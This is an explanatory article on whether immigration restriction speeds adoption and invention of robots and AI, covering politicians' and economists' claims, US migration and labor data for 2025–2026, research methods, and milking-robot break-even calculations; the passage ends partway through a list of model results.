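# Does labor scarcity from immigration restriction speed up automation by robots and AI?

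## The claim that fewer immigrants mean faster automation

Many politicians, economists and employers hold that a country that admits fewer foreign workers will automate sooner. They reason that restriction creates labor scarcity, a fall in the supply of some kind of worker relative to demand, which raises the cost of hiring that worker. An orchard owner who must pay more for pickers has more reason to buy a picking machine, and an engineer has more reason to design one. Critics of immigration have argued this way for decades. Mark Krikorian, who heads the Center for Immigration Studies, a US group that favors lower immigration, made the case at length in a 2008 book. In an extract on the advocacy site Open Borders, he recalls economists' complaint that West Germany's recruitment of Turkish and Yugoslav workers in the 1950s and 1960s slowed investment in machinery while Japan bought robots.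 Since 2025, US officials have used the argument to defend their restrictions.

Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before. A firm adopts a technology when it starts using one that already exists. Invention is the creation of a new technology, and researchers often measure it by counting patents. According to Jenkins, in *Mass Immigration Is Holding Back American Modernization*, an article for the restrictionist campaign group NumbersUSA, the Dutch company Lely brought the first robotic milking system to market in 1992. Dale Hemminger, a dairy farmer in upstate New York, installed such machines in 2007, after immigration authorities arrested one of the farm's workers. The arrest may well have prompted him to adopt the technology, but it could not have prompted the invention, since milking robots had already been on the market for fifteen years.

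### Who makes the claim

The best-known recent version of the claim comes from US Vice President J.D. Vance. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), delivered to technology founders and investors on March 18, Vance called cheap labor "a crutch that inhibits innovation" and compared it to an addictive drug. Vance argued that firms that can cut costs by hiring low-paid workers, whether in factories abroad or immigrants at home, have little reason to look for better ways of making their products. As evidence, Vance said that a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more ordering kiosks, a change Vance welcomed without judging the minimum wage itself. Vance also said that productivity has almost always stalled in countries that took in many low-paid foreign workers, citing Canada and the UK. But kiosks are an example of firms adopting technology, and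 a country can have many kiosks and still have poor productivity growth. Nor did Vance name, for comparison, any country that had admitted few immigrants and done better.

Other officials made similar claims. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025) that unrestricted immigration and cheap labor had been a substitute for raising productivity with technology. When farm groups warned that deportations would disrupt the food supply, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins replied that "the answer on this is automation", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US farm secretary says 'no amnesty' for farmworkers from deportation* (2025). President Donald Trump also predicted that robots would help fill thousands of mechanics' jobs at Ford, but he attributed the shortage to a strong economy in an interview described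 in the Washington Examiner's *Trump hypes robots as 'big factor' as Ford struggles to fill thousands*.

By February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares nonpartisan forecasts for the US Congress, had cut its projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million people, partly because of immigration policy. It also projected that AI would make US output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the ...* that the office described AI as an "offsetting factor". This is a weaker claim than Vance's, because AI could make up for missing workers even if the shortage did nothing to speed up automation.

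Lant Pritchett, a development economist who wants far more labor migration, also believes that restricting immigration speeds up automation, and deplores the effect. Foreign Affairs' *Immigration Before Automation* (2023) introduces an essay in which Pritchett argued that rich countries should let people move to where employers need them and stop pouring resources into technologies that destroy jobs. Brookings' *People over Robots* (2023), a panel transcript, records Pritchett's reasoning. Pritchett said that rich countries face a lasting shortage of native-born workers, while poorer countries will add about 1.4 billion people of working age. People's productivity depends mostly on where they work, so a truck driver who moves from a poor country to the United States produces far more there. Because US border policy keeps such drivers out, American engineers and entrepreneurs work on replacing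 drivers with machines. In Pritchett's view, the planet's scarcest talent is being used to save labor, one of its most abundant resources. "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention," Pritchett told the audience. Pritchett added that machines developed for rich countries' labor shortages also spread to countries that have no shortage, and gave the example of the French grocery chain Carrefour, which had just introduced self-checkout in Kenya.

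In *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths*, published on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan, an economist who favors open borders, called Vance's crutch argument "correct — and deeply misleading." He likened it to the broken-window fallacy, the mistake of counting a smashed window as a gain because the owner replaces it with a better one. The owner could already have bought the better window but preferred to spend the money on something else. Caplan also argued that inventive talent is limited, and that a government that cuts off a plentiful supply of labor directs that talent to a problem cheap workers had already solved, instead of unsolved problems such as death. He compared this to a former instructor's proposal to double the gasoline tax every year so that the brightest minds would look for a substitute, a policy he considered foolish even though it would make them look.

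This reply assumes that a new harvester draws engineers away from more valuable work, though some of them might otherwise have designed nothing important. It also assumes that prices before the restriction already reflected everything a new machine would be worth. But inventors rarely capture the whole benefit of an invention, and a machine that works poorly at first may become cheaper than even low-paid labor after years of use. In that case, the scarcity that started the process did some lasting good. Caplan's argument also covers only innovation, not the wages of low-skilled natives, which are the usual argument for restriction.

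Vance, Pritchett and Caplan agree that fewer immigrants mean faster automation but disagree about whether that is good. Their agreement doesn't show that the effect is large, and other economists doubt even its direction. In July 2026 Oren Cass, a commentator who favors less immigration, asked in the *Financial Times* why employers with endless access to exploitable labor would ever invest in higher productivity. Boudreaux (2026), in *Oren Cass Again Swings and Misses in His Attempt to Discredit Economists*, replied that a larger workforce makes a larger market, which allows more specialization, and that low-skilled workers can complement machines as well as compete with them. Boudreaux cited the economic historian Joseph Ferrie, who found that US manufacturing mechanized fastest in the areas where a large unskilled workforce suddenly arrived in the 1840s and early 1850s. Artisans had made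 goods by hand, but the new machines needed many unskilled workers.

Cass's column drew on work by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Daniel (2026) notes in *Mass immigration is not the silver bullet economists think it is*. That work, *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), studies birth rates and links lower ones to faster growth in output per working-age adult and to more patents on labor-saving technology. The economics writer Noah Smith says the result could be read as a case against immigration, but he doubts it because people, immigrants included, are customers as well as workers, and a firm buys a robot only if someone will buy what the robot makes.

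### The four premises

The claim is a chain, and all four links have to hold before a tighter border can speed up today's automation.

1. Immigration restriction makes labor scarce.
2. Scarce labor leads firms to adopt machines.
3. Demand for machines leads to the invention of new ones.
4. What held for harvesters and factory robots holds for today's robots and for AI software, meaning models and agents that do cognitive tasks on a computer, without a body.

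A government that restricts one kind of immigration can prevent labor scarcity by making another kind easier. Krikorian (2025), in *Trump plan to cut farmworker wages hurts America's competitiveness*, accused the Trump administration of doing this. While Rollins promised automation, the Labor Department lowered the minimum wage that farmers must pay foreign guest workers, whom the government admits for a limited time to work for a particular employer. Cheaper guest workers give farmers less reason to mechanize.

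The cost of foreign labor can also rise without new immigration restrictions. Krikorian writes in his book that the Florida sugar industry, which had relied on West Indian cane cutters, faced a wave of lawsuits over broken contracts starting in the 1980s. Honoring the contracts cost so much that growers turned to machines, and by the 1997–98 season the largest producer, U.S. Sugar, cut all its cane mechanically. The case supports the claim that higher labor costs lead employers to adopt machines, but it doesn't show whether restricting immigration raises those costs.

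Raisin growing offers evidence on both the invention and the adoption of labor-saving methods. Starting in the 1950s, Australian growers, who had no large supply of foreign farm workers, developed a way to dry grapes on the vine that removes most of the hand labor at harvest. Krikorian writes that half a century later, growers used it for less than a third of California's crop, and blames immigrant labor for the delay. That explanation is reasonable, but the method also requires new trellises, which gives growers with mature vines a reason to wait regardless of what pickers cost.

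The claims about AI are so far forecasts. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, predicted in April 2024 that countries with shrinking populations and closed borders would rapidly develop robotics and AI, in a remark quoted by The Sociable. The demographer Steven Ruggles expects the US workforce to shrink by 2.1 million in the decade after 2030, mainly because of low birth rates, and calls such a shortage a huge incentive to adopt AI, according to InternetUA's *Замість масового безробіття — дефіцит кадрів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Neither prediction is based on a case in which a shortage of immigrants sped up the adoption of AI software.

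### Three meanings of "accelerate"

People who say that restriction speeds up automation may mean that each remaining worker uses more machines, that engineers invent new machines sooner, or that the country produces more per person. In his speech, Vance uses "innovation" for all three. Open Borders distinguishes adjustment, in which a country switches to a more machine-heavy method that is already known, from true innovation, which creates a new method. Vipul Naik, a contributor, proposes testing for true innovation by checking whether countries without the labor shortage also adopt the machine. Cash machines pass because banks all over the world installed them, but Naik judges that Japanese cleaning robots fail.

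Machines per worker can rise while output per person falls. In an invented example, a valley has 80 residents, who each produce $50,000 a year in various trades, and 20 migrants, who each pick $30,000 worth of fruit by hand. Total output is $4.6 million, or $46,000 per person. The migrants then have to leave, and 20 residents give up their trades to build, run and repair machines that harvest the same crop. The other 60 residents still produce $3 million, and the fruit is still worth $600,000. Total output is now $3.6 million, or $45,000 per person.

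The outcome depends on how much labor the machines save. If ten residents could have done the job, output per person would have risen to $51,250. With fifteen, it would have risen to $48,125, but only because the lowest earners were no longer counted. The residents, who used to produce $50,000 each, would be worse off. Jenkins reports that output per worker on Hemminger's farm rose from roughly 800,000 to 2.5 million pounds of milk a year, with about half the former workforce. The farm is very productive, but the effect on the country also depends on what the robots cost and on what the departed workers would have produced elsewhere.

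### What an employer can do when workers vanish

Jenkins writes that employers who lose cheap workers must raise wages or invest in technology, and that American workers gain either way. Employers have more choices than that. Take a strawberry grower who loses half the picking crew just before the season. The grower can:

- raise pay, to draw pickers from other farms or other trades;
- find other workers, such as guest workers, teenagers or, as Rollins suggested, people who receive government aid;
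- buy machines, if a machine exists that can pick strawberries without bruising them;
- change product, for example by planting wheat, which needs far less labor (economists call such a shift output-mix adjustment, and it requires no change in how anyone grows either crop);
- move, by renting land in Mexico and shipping the fruit north;
- shrink, by leaving part of the crop in the field, planting fewer acres next year or selling the farm (contraction).

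Of the ways farms can respond to an immigration restriction, only buying machines is automation. The other responses can reduce the number of pickers just as much, so a fall in employment after a restriction doesn't prove that machines replaced workers.

Software also lets people work in a country without moving there. The Marginal Revolution blog post *False Necessity is the Mother of Dumb Invention* (2024) describes shops that use cashiers in the Philippines, who work by remote link for much less than local pay, and other shops that use AI cashiers. A shopkeeper who cannot find local staff may choose either. The post warns that AI cashiers could displace the remote ones, leaving machines to do low-productivity work that willing people could have done.

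### How researchers isolate the effect

Jenkins also points to Florida, which in May 2023 required all private employers with 25 or more workers to check new hires against E-Verify, a federal database of people with permission to work. Average real wages in the state rose 6.4% over the next 32 months. This figure compares Florida only with its own past, so it combines the law's effect with everything else that affected wages in those months, including changes that also raised wages in states without such a law.

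A difference-in-differences design removes part of that mixture by comparing changes over time in places that a policy hit hard with changes in places that it affected little or not at all. Suppose guest workers pick most of the apples in Alder County and almost none in Birch County, and the government ends the guest-worker program. Over the next five years, Alder goes from 10 harvesting machines per 1,000 acres to 25, while Birch goes from 12 to 20, perhaps because machines became cheaper everywhere. Subtracting Birch's gain of 8 from Alder's gain of 15 gives the estimated effect of ending the program, 7 machines per 1,000 acres.

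The estimate is sound only if Alder would also have gained 8 machines had the program continued. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two counties had similar trends in machine numbers in earlier years. The comparison can also understate the policy's effect when the policy leads to new inventions. If the shortage in Alder prompts a manufacturer to build a better harvester, farmers in Birch can buy it too, which raises the baseline.

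Comparing places by how many immigrants arrive can mislead, because migrants go where jobs are plentiful, and firms in booming towns also buy more machines. Robots and immigrants might therefore rise together even if immigration leads firms to buy fewer robots. A shift-share design deals with this by predicting each place's inflow from where earlier migrants settled. Suppose a fifth of all migrants from one country lived in Port City in 1990 and a twentieth in Mill Town, and 100,000 more people arrive from that country over the next decade. The method assigns 20,000 of them to Port City and 5,000 to Mill Town, however well either town is doing. If Port City has 400,000 workers and Mill Town 200,000, the predicted inflows equal 5% and 2.5% of the workforce. Researchers then test whether firms in places with larger predicted inflows bought fewer machines.

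The method is named for the national inflow, the "shift", and each town's portion of earlier migrants, the "share". It works only if whatever drew migrants to Port City before 1990 does not also affect how many machines its firms buy today. For example, garment workshops might have attracted the early migrants and might also be slow to automate for reasons unrelated to immigration. Another problem is that when the same towns receive migrants decade after decade, the estimate mixes firms' response to the newest arrivals with their delayed response to earlier ones.

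## Whether immigration restriction makes labor scarce

A country that admits fewer immigrants will usually have fewer workers than it otherwise would, but that alone doesn't make labor scarce. Hiring becomes more expensive only if the supply of workers falls by more than employers' demand for them. Demand may fall too, because immigrants are also customers. Other people may take the jobs that immigrants leave, and the government may admit replacements on a different visa. Since January 2025, when the second Trump administration began restricting nearly every form of immigration, the United States has been a large test of whether restriction makes labor scarce.

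### How demand falls along with supply

In a hypothetical town, 10,000 workers all earn the same and spend their pay locally. A thousand of them are roofers, and 500 of the roofers are migrants. If the migrants have to leave, the town loses 5% of its income, and spending on everything, including roofs, falls by about 5%. The number of roofers falls by half, so roofers become scarce and their pay rises. The barbers all stay but have 5% fewer customers, so barbers become easier to hire. Roofing firms then have more reason to buy machines, while barbershops have less.

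A shortage of roofers shrinks if barbers retrain as roofers or if workers arrive from elsewhere, as Mexicans, Canadians and Americans from other regions did in many cities after the 1920s quotas on European immigrants. The shortage may also put other residents out of work. A builder who can't find framers puts up fewer houses and so needs fewer electricians. Economists call framers and electricians complements because the loss of one lowers demand for the other. If many US-born workers are complements to immigrants, restriction can leave immigrants' jobs unfilled and US-born workers unemployed at the same time.

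### How far migration to the United States has fallen

Net migration is the number of people who move to a country minus the number who leave. In *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026) estimated that US net migration in 2025 was between −10,000 and −295,000, the first negative figure in at least half a century. The three economists, who work at the Washington think tanks the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, combined separate figures for each kind of arrival and departure.

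| Flow | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Border arrivals given temporary entry or a court date | 1,410,000 | 67,000–70,000 |
| Temporary visas, excluding short-term tourism and business | 2,170,000 | 1,940,000–1,990,000 |
| Green cards issued abroad | 670,000 | 560,000–575,000 |
| Entries that officials did not detect | 270,000 | 22,000–39,000 |
| Refugees | 105,000 | 7,600–12,000 |
| Deportations | 285,000 | 310,000–315,000 |

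The fall in arrivals explains far more of the change than deportations, which rose by only about a tenth. The number of people who left on their own because of enforcement is the least certain part. Edelberg and colleagues estimated it at 210,000 to 405,000 but had little data. The Congressional Budget Office assumed fewer such departures and estimated net migration of about +400,000 for the same year.

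The three economists later lowered their estimates. Their December update, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), projects net migration of between −890,000 and −340,000 for 2026. At the midpoint, the US population would shrink by about 115,000 people that year, according to Brown's *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (2026).

Counts of lost entries are larger because they exclude departures. Xu (2026), writing with David Bier for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors more immigration, estimated at the end of November that the administration's restrictions had cut legal entries by 2.2 million since January 2025, including about 1 million workers. The cuts reach well beyond low-paid jobs. In April, the Cato Institute (2026) reported that H-1B visas, which go mainly to college-educated specialists, were down 25%.

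These are large changes in migration flows, but employers hire from the whole population already in the country. Camarota and Richwine (2026), in *The Employment Effects of Immigration Enforcement*, published by the restrictionist Center for Immigration Studies, put the immigrant population at 53.3 million when Trump took office, up from 45.0 million four years earlier. Even the largest estimated net outflows for 2025 and 2026 total about 1.2 million people, roughly 2% of that population. Restriction began after an unusually large increase in the number of workers and has so far reversed only a small part of it. Employers who depend on new immigrants to replace workers who quit will notice the change much sooner than others.

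### Counting the foreign-born workforce

The number of foreign-born workers is hard to establish. The standard source is the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian population by nativity and sex* shows a foreign-born labor force of 33.7 million in March 2025, including people looking for work. Later figures have swung widely. A headline from the financial site Zero Hedge, reposted in *Foreign-born workers soar by 809K in October* (2026), reported an increase of 809,000 foreign-born workers in October 2026 alone, although every estimate of migration implied a decrease.

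The survey's method explains much of the confusion. Statisticians scale up households' answers to match population totals that the government projects in advance, and they fixed the 2025 totals in late 2024, before anyone knew how far immigration would fall. If immigrants leave or stop answering the survey, the scaling makes up the difference by raising the estimated number of US-born people. Edelberg and colleagues point out that the data behind a widely quoted fall of 2 million in the foreign-born population also imply an implausible rise of more than 2 million in the US-born population. The survey is more reliable for rates, such as the percentage of US-born men who have a job.

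The same caution applies to the total labor force. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026), a research group that supports immigration, calculated that the labor force shrank by 1.34 million between January 2025 and June 2026, to 169.4 million. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), the jobs report for August, shows a further drop to 169.1 million in July. But the survey's count of the population aged 16 and over grew by about 1.3 million between August 2025 and July 2026. The labor force shrank in the survey because the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.3% to 61.4%. Those who dropped out may include immigrants afraid to go to work, retirees, and people who gave up looking because employers weren't hiring.

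### Whether the national job market tightened

When the population grows more slowly, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Edelberg and colleagues estimated this sustainable pace of job growth at well over 100,000 jobs a month in 2022 to 2024 and 20,000 to 50,000 a month in the second half of 2025. For 2026, they projected an average between −20,000 and +50,000 a month.

Comparing actual job growth with that pace shows whether workers or jobs were in shorter supply. In the second half of 2025, employers added about 14,500 jobs a month, slightly below the sustainable range, and the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points. Workers as a whole became slightly easier to find, even though immigration had collapsed. But in November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment still fell to 4%, according to Scripps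 News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A shrinking workforce would produce both declines, but one month is weak evidence, and unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work.

The job market for US-born workers had not improved by mid-2026. Their unemployment rate was 4.6% in June, up from 4.4% a year earlier, the National Foundation for American Policy reports. The share of US-born adults working or looking for work fell from 61.4% in February 2025 to 61% in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If employers had been competing hard to replace immigrant workers, that share should have risen.

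Workers may not have become scarce, partly because businesses also lost customers. Edelberg and colleagues estimated that immigrants spent $40 billion to $60 billion less in 2025 than in 2024, and projected a further drop of $10 billion to $40 billion in 2026. Fewer immigrants were in the country, and those who remained spent less because they were uncertain about the future or avoided going out. Businesses that did not expect the drop in sales then laid people off. The economists expect little effect on inflation because supply and demand fall together. Some occupations could still have severe shortages while others have surpluses, as with the roofers and barbers.

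Responding to the December estimates, the White House conceded that lower population growth means lower employment growth but said that illegal immigration holds down wages (Marketplace, *U.S. population could shrink due to Trump's anti-immigrant policies, report finds*, 2026). FWD.us, a group that campaigns for immigration, reviewed recent studies and concluded that wage growth for US-born workers has slowed (*The Economic Impact of Current Immigration Policies on Americans*, 2026). National wage trends can't settle whether restriction raises pay, because tariffs and much else changed in the same months.

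### What happened where arrests surged

*Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, National Bureau of Economic Research, May 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing areas within the United States. It uses records of arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from October 2023 to October 2025 and the monthly household survey up to November 2025. It divides the country into 58 areas, mostly whole states, with California, New York and Texas split into smaller parts.

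Arrests rose everywhere in 2025, but in some areas they roughly doubled within a single month, rising by about 50 per 100,000 non-citizens. Cox and East used a difference-in-differences design, with these hard-hit areas as the treated group and the others as the comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, arrests in the hard-hit areas rose by 114%. Cox and East checked that employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the surges. They also repeated the analysis for 2016 and 2017, as if the same areas had seen surges at the start of Trump's first term, and found no effect.

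The survey doesn't ask about legal status, so Cox and East counted foreign-born people aged 20 to 64 with no more than a high school education as "likely undocumented." This group inevitably includes some legal residents. The study focused on agriculture, construction, manufacturing and wholesale trade, where many workers are undocumented and most are men.

Among likely undocumented people still in the country, the share with a job fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 4%, after a surge. For men it fell by 5%, and they worked about two fewer hours a week. Cox and East attribute this to fear of meeting ICE agents at work or on the way there. They calculate that about six men stopped working for every arrest, compared with 2.3 for every person detained under a similar program during Barack Obama's first term. This count excludes the people ICE removed, so the full loss of workers was larger.

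US-born workers in the same sectors did not fill the gap. Cox and East could rule out a rise in their employment rate of more than 0.1 percentage points. Among US-born men with no more than a high school education, employment fell by 1.3%, or about one job for every six lost by likely undocumented men. Cox and East found no such loss among US-born women or better-educated men. US-born men also tended to lose the most work in the industries where undocumented men did, and the largest loss among undocumented men was in construction. This could happen because US-born men's jobs depend on work done by undocumented men, as an electrician's job depends on a framer's, or because an industry lost customers. Cox and East give both explanations in a revised abstract. In slides on the study, East also reports job losses for US-born men in industries that depend on consumer spending.

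Cox and East found no evidence that employers raised wages to attract US-born workers. This finding bears most directly on automation, but the estimate is imprecise. It shows hourly pay for US-born workers rising by 11 cents, on an average of $22.86, with a margin of error from a cut of about 2% to a raise of about 3%. The expected raise was also too small for the study to detect. Undocumented immigrants held about 16% of construction jobs, the highest share in the four sectors, so if 5% of them stopped working, the industry lost about 0.8% of its workers. Even if every 1% fall in the workforce raised pay by 1%, pay would rise by only 0.8%.

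The data also cover only the first months after each surge, when a builder may still be finishing jobs at prices agreed earlier, or may expect arrests to subside. Raising pay permanently or ordering machinery makes sense only if employers expect the shortage to last. The study can therefore show that employers didn't quickly hire US-born replacements, but not what they will do after several years. It has no data on machines.

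Cox and East's study also measures only the effect of extra arrests. Border arrivals collapsed for both the areas hit hard by arrests and the comparison areas, so if that collapse raised wages everywhere, the study would not detect that increase. Arrests may also affect demand differently from a visa limit, since frightened residents shop less, while immigrants kept out by a visa limit were not yet spending money locally.

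A White House spokesperson responded to the study by saying there is "no shortage of American minds and hands" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Vance's argument that cheap foreign labor keeps firms from innovating. If Americans fill the jobs at the old wage, employers face no shortage and have no new reason to automate. Both claims can hold only if Americans take the jobs at higher pay.

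### Guest workers as replacements

In farming, the government lets employers replace lost workers through the H-2A visa, which admits foreign workers for seasonal jobs when farmers can't find enough workers in the United States. Farmers must provide housing and pay for travel. To keep foreign hiring from pulling down local pay, they must also pay at least an hourly minimum that the Labor Department sets for each state. Congress has set no annual limit on these visas. The Labor Department approved about 48,000 H-2A jobs in fiscal year 2005 and about 385,000 in fiscal year 2024.

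In October 2025 the department lowered the required wage, the change that Krikorian criticized as harmful to mechanization. The new rule based the wage on a different survey, created a lower rate for entry-level work and let farmers count part of the value of housing against guest workers' pay. The department justified the change partly by arguing that farms risked a labor shortage because illegal border crossings had nearly ended.

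The H-2A farm visa has no cap, which limits how expensive farm labor can become. Suppose a local picker costs a grower $18 an hour and an H-2A worker costs $22, including housing, travel and fees. If deportations make local pickers scarce, growers will bid up local pay to about $22 and then turn to the visa. If the government cuts the required H-2A wage by $2, they will stop at about $20. A harvesting machine would then have to cost less than $20 per hour of labor it replaces, however strict border enforcement is.

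Dairies generally can't use the H-2A visa because they need workers all year, so a dairy farmer like Hemminger has fewer alternatives to milking robots. Builders can't use it either, and the H-2B visa for other seasonal work has an annual cap. The same restriction can therefore make milkers and framers scarce while hardly changing the cost of hiring apple pickers.

### A test for scarcity

Employment figures alone aren't enough to tell whether labor is scarce, because employment falls when fewer workers are available and also when customers buy less. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by tracking wages, vacancies and hours for one occupation in one area and comparing them with those in similar occupations that lost few immigrants.

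When roofers are scarce, roofing firms offer higher pay, their vacancies stay open longer and the remaining roofers work more overtime. When demand for roofs has fallen, firms advertise fewer jobs and cut hours, and pay stagnates. Sometimes vacancies and overtime rise but pay does not, perhaps because employers expect the shortage to pass or can soon bring in guest workers at a fixed wage. These employers have trouble hiring but little reason yet to invest in machines that will take years to pay off.

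Average wages can rise when low-paid workers leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a crew of ten has four laborers earning $16 an hour and six carpenters earning $26, for an average of $22. If two laborers leave, the average rises to $23.50. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a raise by tracking the pay of the same people over time, or the wages that employers advertise for the same job.

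In the four sectors that Cox and East studied, pay did not measurably rise, and US-born employees' working week did not lengthen by more than about eight minutes. Neither result suggests scarcity. But the study did not measure vacancies, and it averaged pay across farms, building sites, factories and warehouses, so it could have missed a sharp rise in roofers' wages if factory wages did not change.

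## When a firm replaces missing workers with existing machines

An employer who struggles to hire has reason to buy a machine only if it costs less than the workers it would replace. Binyamin Appelbaum, a New York Times columnist, argued in WNYC's *Why Fewer Immigrants Doesn't Mean More Jobs* that for many jobs the cost of a machine lies between the pay of immigrants and the pay that would attract Americans. If so, an employer who loses immigrant workers will automate before raising pay enough to attract Americans. Whether this holds for a given job depends on what the machine costs and how much work it saves, and the answer can differ between neighboring farms.

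### The break-even wage

Suppose a machine costs P dollars. Each year its owner pays interest at a rate r on that sum, or gives up the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. The machine also loses a fraction d of its value, which accountants call depreciation, and needs m dollars of upkeep. It therefore costs (r + d)P + m a year. If it replaces n workers who each earn w a year, it saves nw in wages, and the firm gains by buying it if

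nw > (r + d)P + m.

Dividing by n gives the break-even wage, the wage at which the machine and the workers cost the same:

w* = ((r + d)P + m) / n.

In *Making the Switch to Robots*, the University of Wisconsin dairy specialist Victor Cabrera works through the decision for a farm with 120 cows. The farm would buy two milking robots for $200,000 each and spend $50,000 on changes to the barn, so P is $450,000. Milking work would fall from 12 hours a day to 1.5, saving 3,833 hours a year. If n is counted in hours, the formula gives an hourly wage.

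The farm borrows the whole sum for ten years at 7.5%. Its yearly payments are 14.57% of the amount borrowed, of which 7.5 points are interest and the other 7.07 can represent depreciation if the robots wear out just as the loan ends. Upkeep is $8,000 per robot. The simple formula leaves out two other effects of robots. Cows get more expensive feed to draw them to the machine, and they give more milk (Cabrera assumes 5% more) because the robots milk them more often.

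| Yearly item | Amount | Break-even wage with this item added |
|---|---|---|
| Loan payments | $65,559 | $17.11 |
| Upkeep | $16,000 | $21.28 |
| Costlier feed | $6,570 | $23.00 |
| Extra milk | −$31,536 | $14.77 |

The farm pays $20 an hour including benefits, so the robots would leave it about $20,000 a year better off, or about $11,000 a year worse off if they didn't increase milk production.

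Some of these inputs are uncertain even for an experienced farmer. University of Wisconsin-Madison Extension surveyed farms that had installed robots and found that time per cow fell by 38% on average, but about 8% of the farms saved no labor, often because of repairs. If Cabrera's farm saved half the hours he assumes, its break-even wage would double to about $29.50. Farm advisers Simon Jette Nantel and Kota Minegishi report in *Robot's annual costs nearly double with age* (2019) that older robots cost far more to keep running. Doubling the upkeep in Cabrera's budget raises the break-even wage to about $19, just under what the farm pays.

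### How a 5% or 20% wage rise changes the decision

Suppose losing immigrant workers raises the farm's labor cost from $20 an hour to $21 (5%) or $24 (20%). The effect depends on how much extra milk the farmer expects.

| Expected gain in milk | Break-even wage | Buy at $20? | Buy at $21? | Buy at $24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.77 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5% | $20.53 | No | Yes | Yes |
| None | $23.00 | No | No | Yes |

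A farmer who expects 5% more milk should buy the robots whatever happens to immigration. The 20% wage rise changes the decision only for farmers whose break-even wage is slightly above the current wage. It adds about $15,000 a year to the cost of the hours that robots would save, less than half the value of 5% more milk. It would also be large by recent standards, since pay for US livestock workers rose 4% in the year to January 2025, to $18.15 an hour, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Farm Labor* (2025).

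The effect on a whole industry therefore depends on how many of its firms are near the threshold. Suppose 1,000 dairies all pay $20 an hour, and the break-even wage is between $20 and $21 for 30 of them and between $21 and $24 for another 120. A 5% wage rise would lead 30 dairies to buy robots, and a 20% rise would lead 150 to do so. In an industry where machines are either clearly worth buying already or several times too expensive, the same wage rises might lead no firm to buy one.

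Robotic milking accounted for 6% of U.S. milk production in 2021, up from 4% in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies*. Jenkins blames cheap immigrant labor for the low figure, noting that about a quarter of Danish and Dutch dairy farms use robots. But these countries differ in more than immigration. *Modelling the adoption of automatic milking systems in Noord-Holland* (Floridi, Bartolini and colleagues, 2013) notes that a Dutch rural development program offered farmers subsidies as high as 35% to 50% of the cost of investments such as milking machinery. A 35% subsidy would cut the break-even wage on Cabrera's farm by about $6 an hour, which would encourage a purchase more than a 20% wage rise would.

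If no machine can do the job, no wage rise can lead a firm to adopt one. Even when a machine exists, a farmer may stop growing a crop before wages reach the break-even level. Jenkins lists cabbage harvesters among the machines already in use around the world. Dale Hemminger, the New York dairy farmer who bought milking robots in 2007, also grows cabbage and relies on seasonal visa workers for much of the work. He told Appelbaum that if those workers couldn't come, he would stop producing cabbage, and Americans would have to import it.

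### Why farms can automate without a rise in wages

The formula takes the wage as given, but wages also change when many farms buy machines. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) models this process. In the model, farmers in a region can grow a crop by hand or with machines, which requires fewer workers per acre. They sell the crop at a world price they can't influence and can rent any amount of equipment at a fixed price. The region has a fixed amount of land and labor.

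The model can be drawn as a graph with workers per acre along the bottom and the wage up the side. At the far right, workers are so plentiful that every farmer uses the hand method. Further left, workers are scarcer and the wage is higher, until the machine method becomes as profitable as the hand method. From there the line is flat. Farmers use both methods, and as workers leave, they switch more land to machines while the wage stays the same. At the left end of the flat stretch, every farm uses machines, and any further loss of workers raises the wage again.

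A hypothetical valley with 1,000 acres and 60 workers shows why the wage stays flat. Farming 100 acres takes ten workers by hand and two with machines, so the valley can employ everyone by farming 500 acres each way. Before wages, using machines costs $800 more per acre each season. It also saves 0.08 of a worker per acre, so the two methods cost the same when the wage is $10,000 a season. If the wage rose above that, every farmer would switch to machines and the valley would need only 20 workers. The other 40 would be looking for jobs, and the wage would fall back. If 18 workers, or 30%, have to leave, farmers cut the land they work by hand to 275 acres and use machines on 725, and the remaining 42 workers still earn $10,000.

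For a crop with no machine method, the wage has no flat stretch in the middle. It rises as workers leave, because each remaining worker has more land to work. But as farmers spread their workers more thinly, the harvest from an extra acre eventually becomes worth less than the acre's rent and materials. Farmers then leave land idle or plant something else, and the wage stops rising. Clemens and colleagues note that if farmers reach this point before machines become worthwhile, they never adopt the machines. Hemminger's cabbage may be such a case.

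Clemens and colleagues then asked how much wages should rise in a state where foreign workers made up 30% of hired seasonal labor and all of them had to leave. They used estimates for postwar US farming, in which capital such as machinery earned 54% of farm income, labor 39%, and land and materials 7%. They also assumed that a 1% rise in the price of labor relative to other inputs leads farmers to use about 1.6% less labor relative to those inputs. The answer depends on what farmers can change:

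- If farmers can't change their equipment, methods or crops, wages rise by about 12%. Each remaining worker has more land and more equipment to work with, and so produces more.
- If farmers can change how much equipment they rent, but not their methods or crops, wages rise by about 3%. They give up the equipment that the missing workers would have used, so each remaining worker gains only extra land, which earns a small part of farm income.
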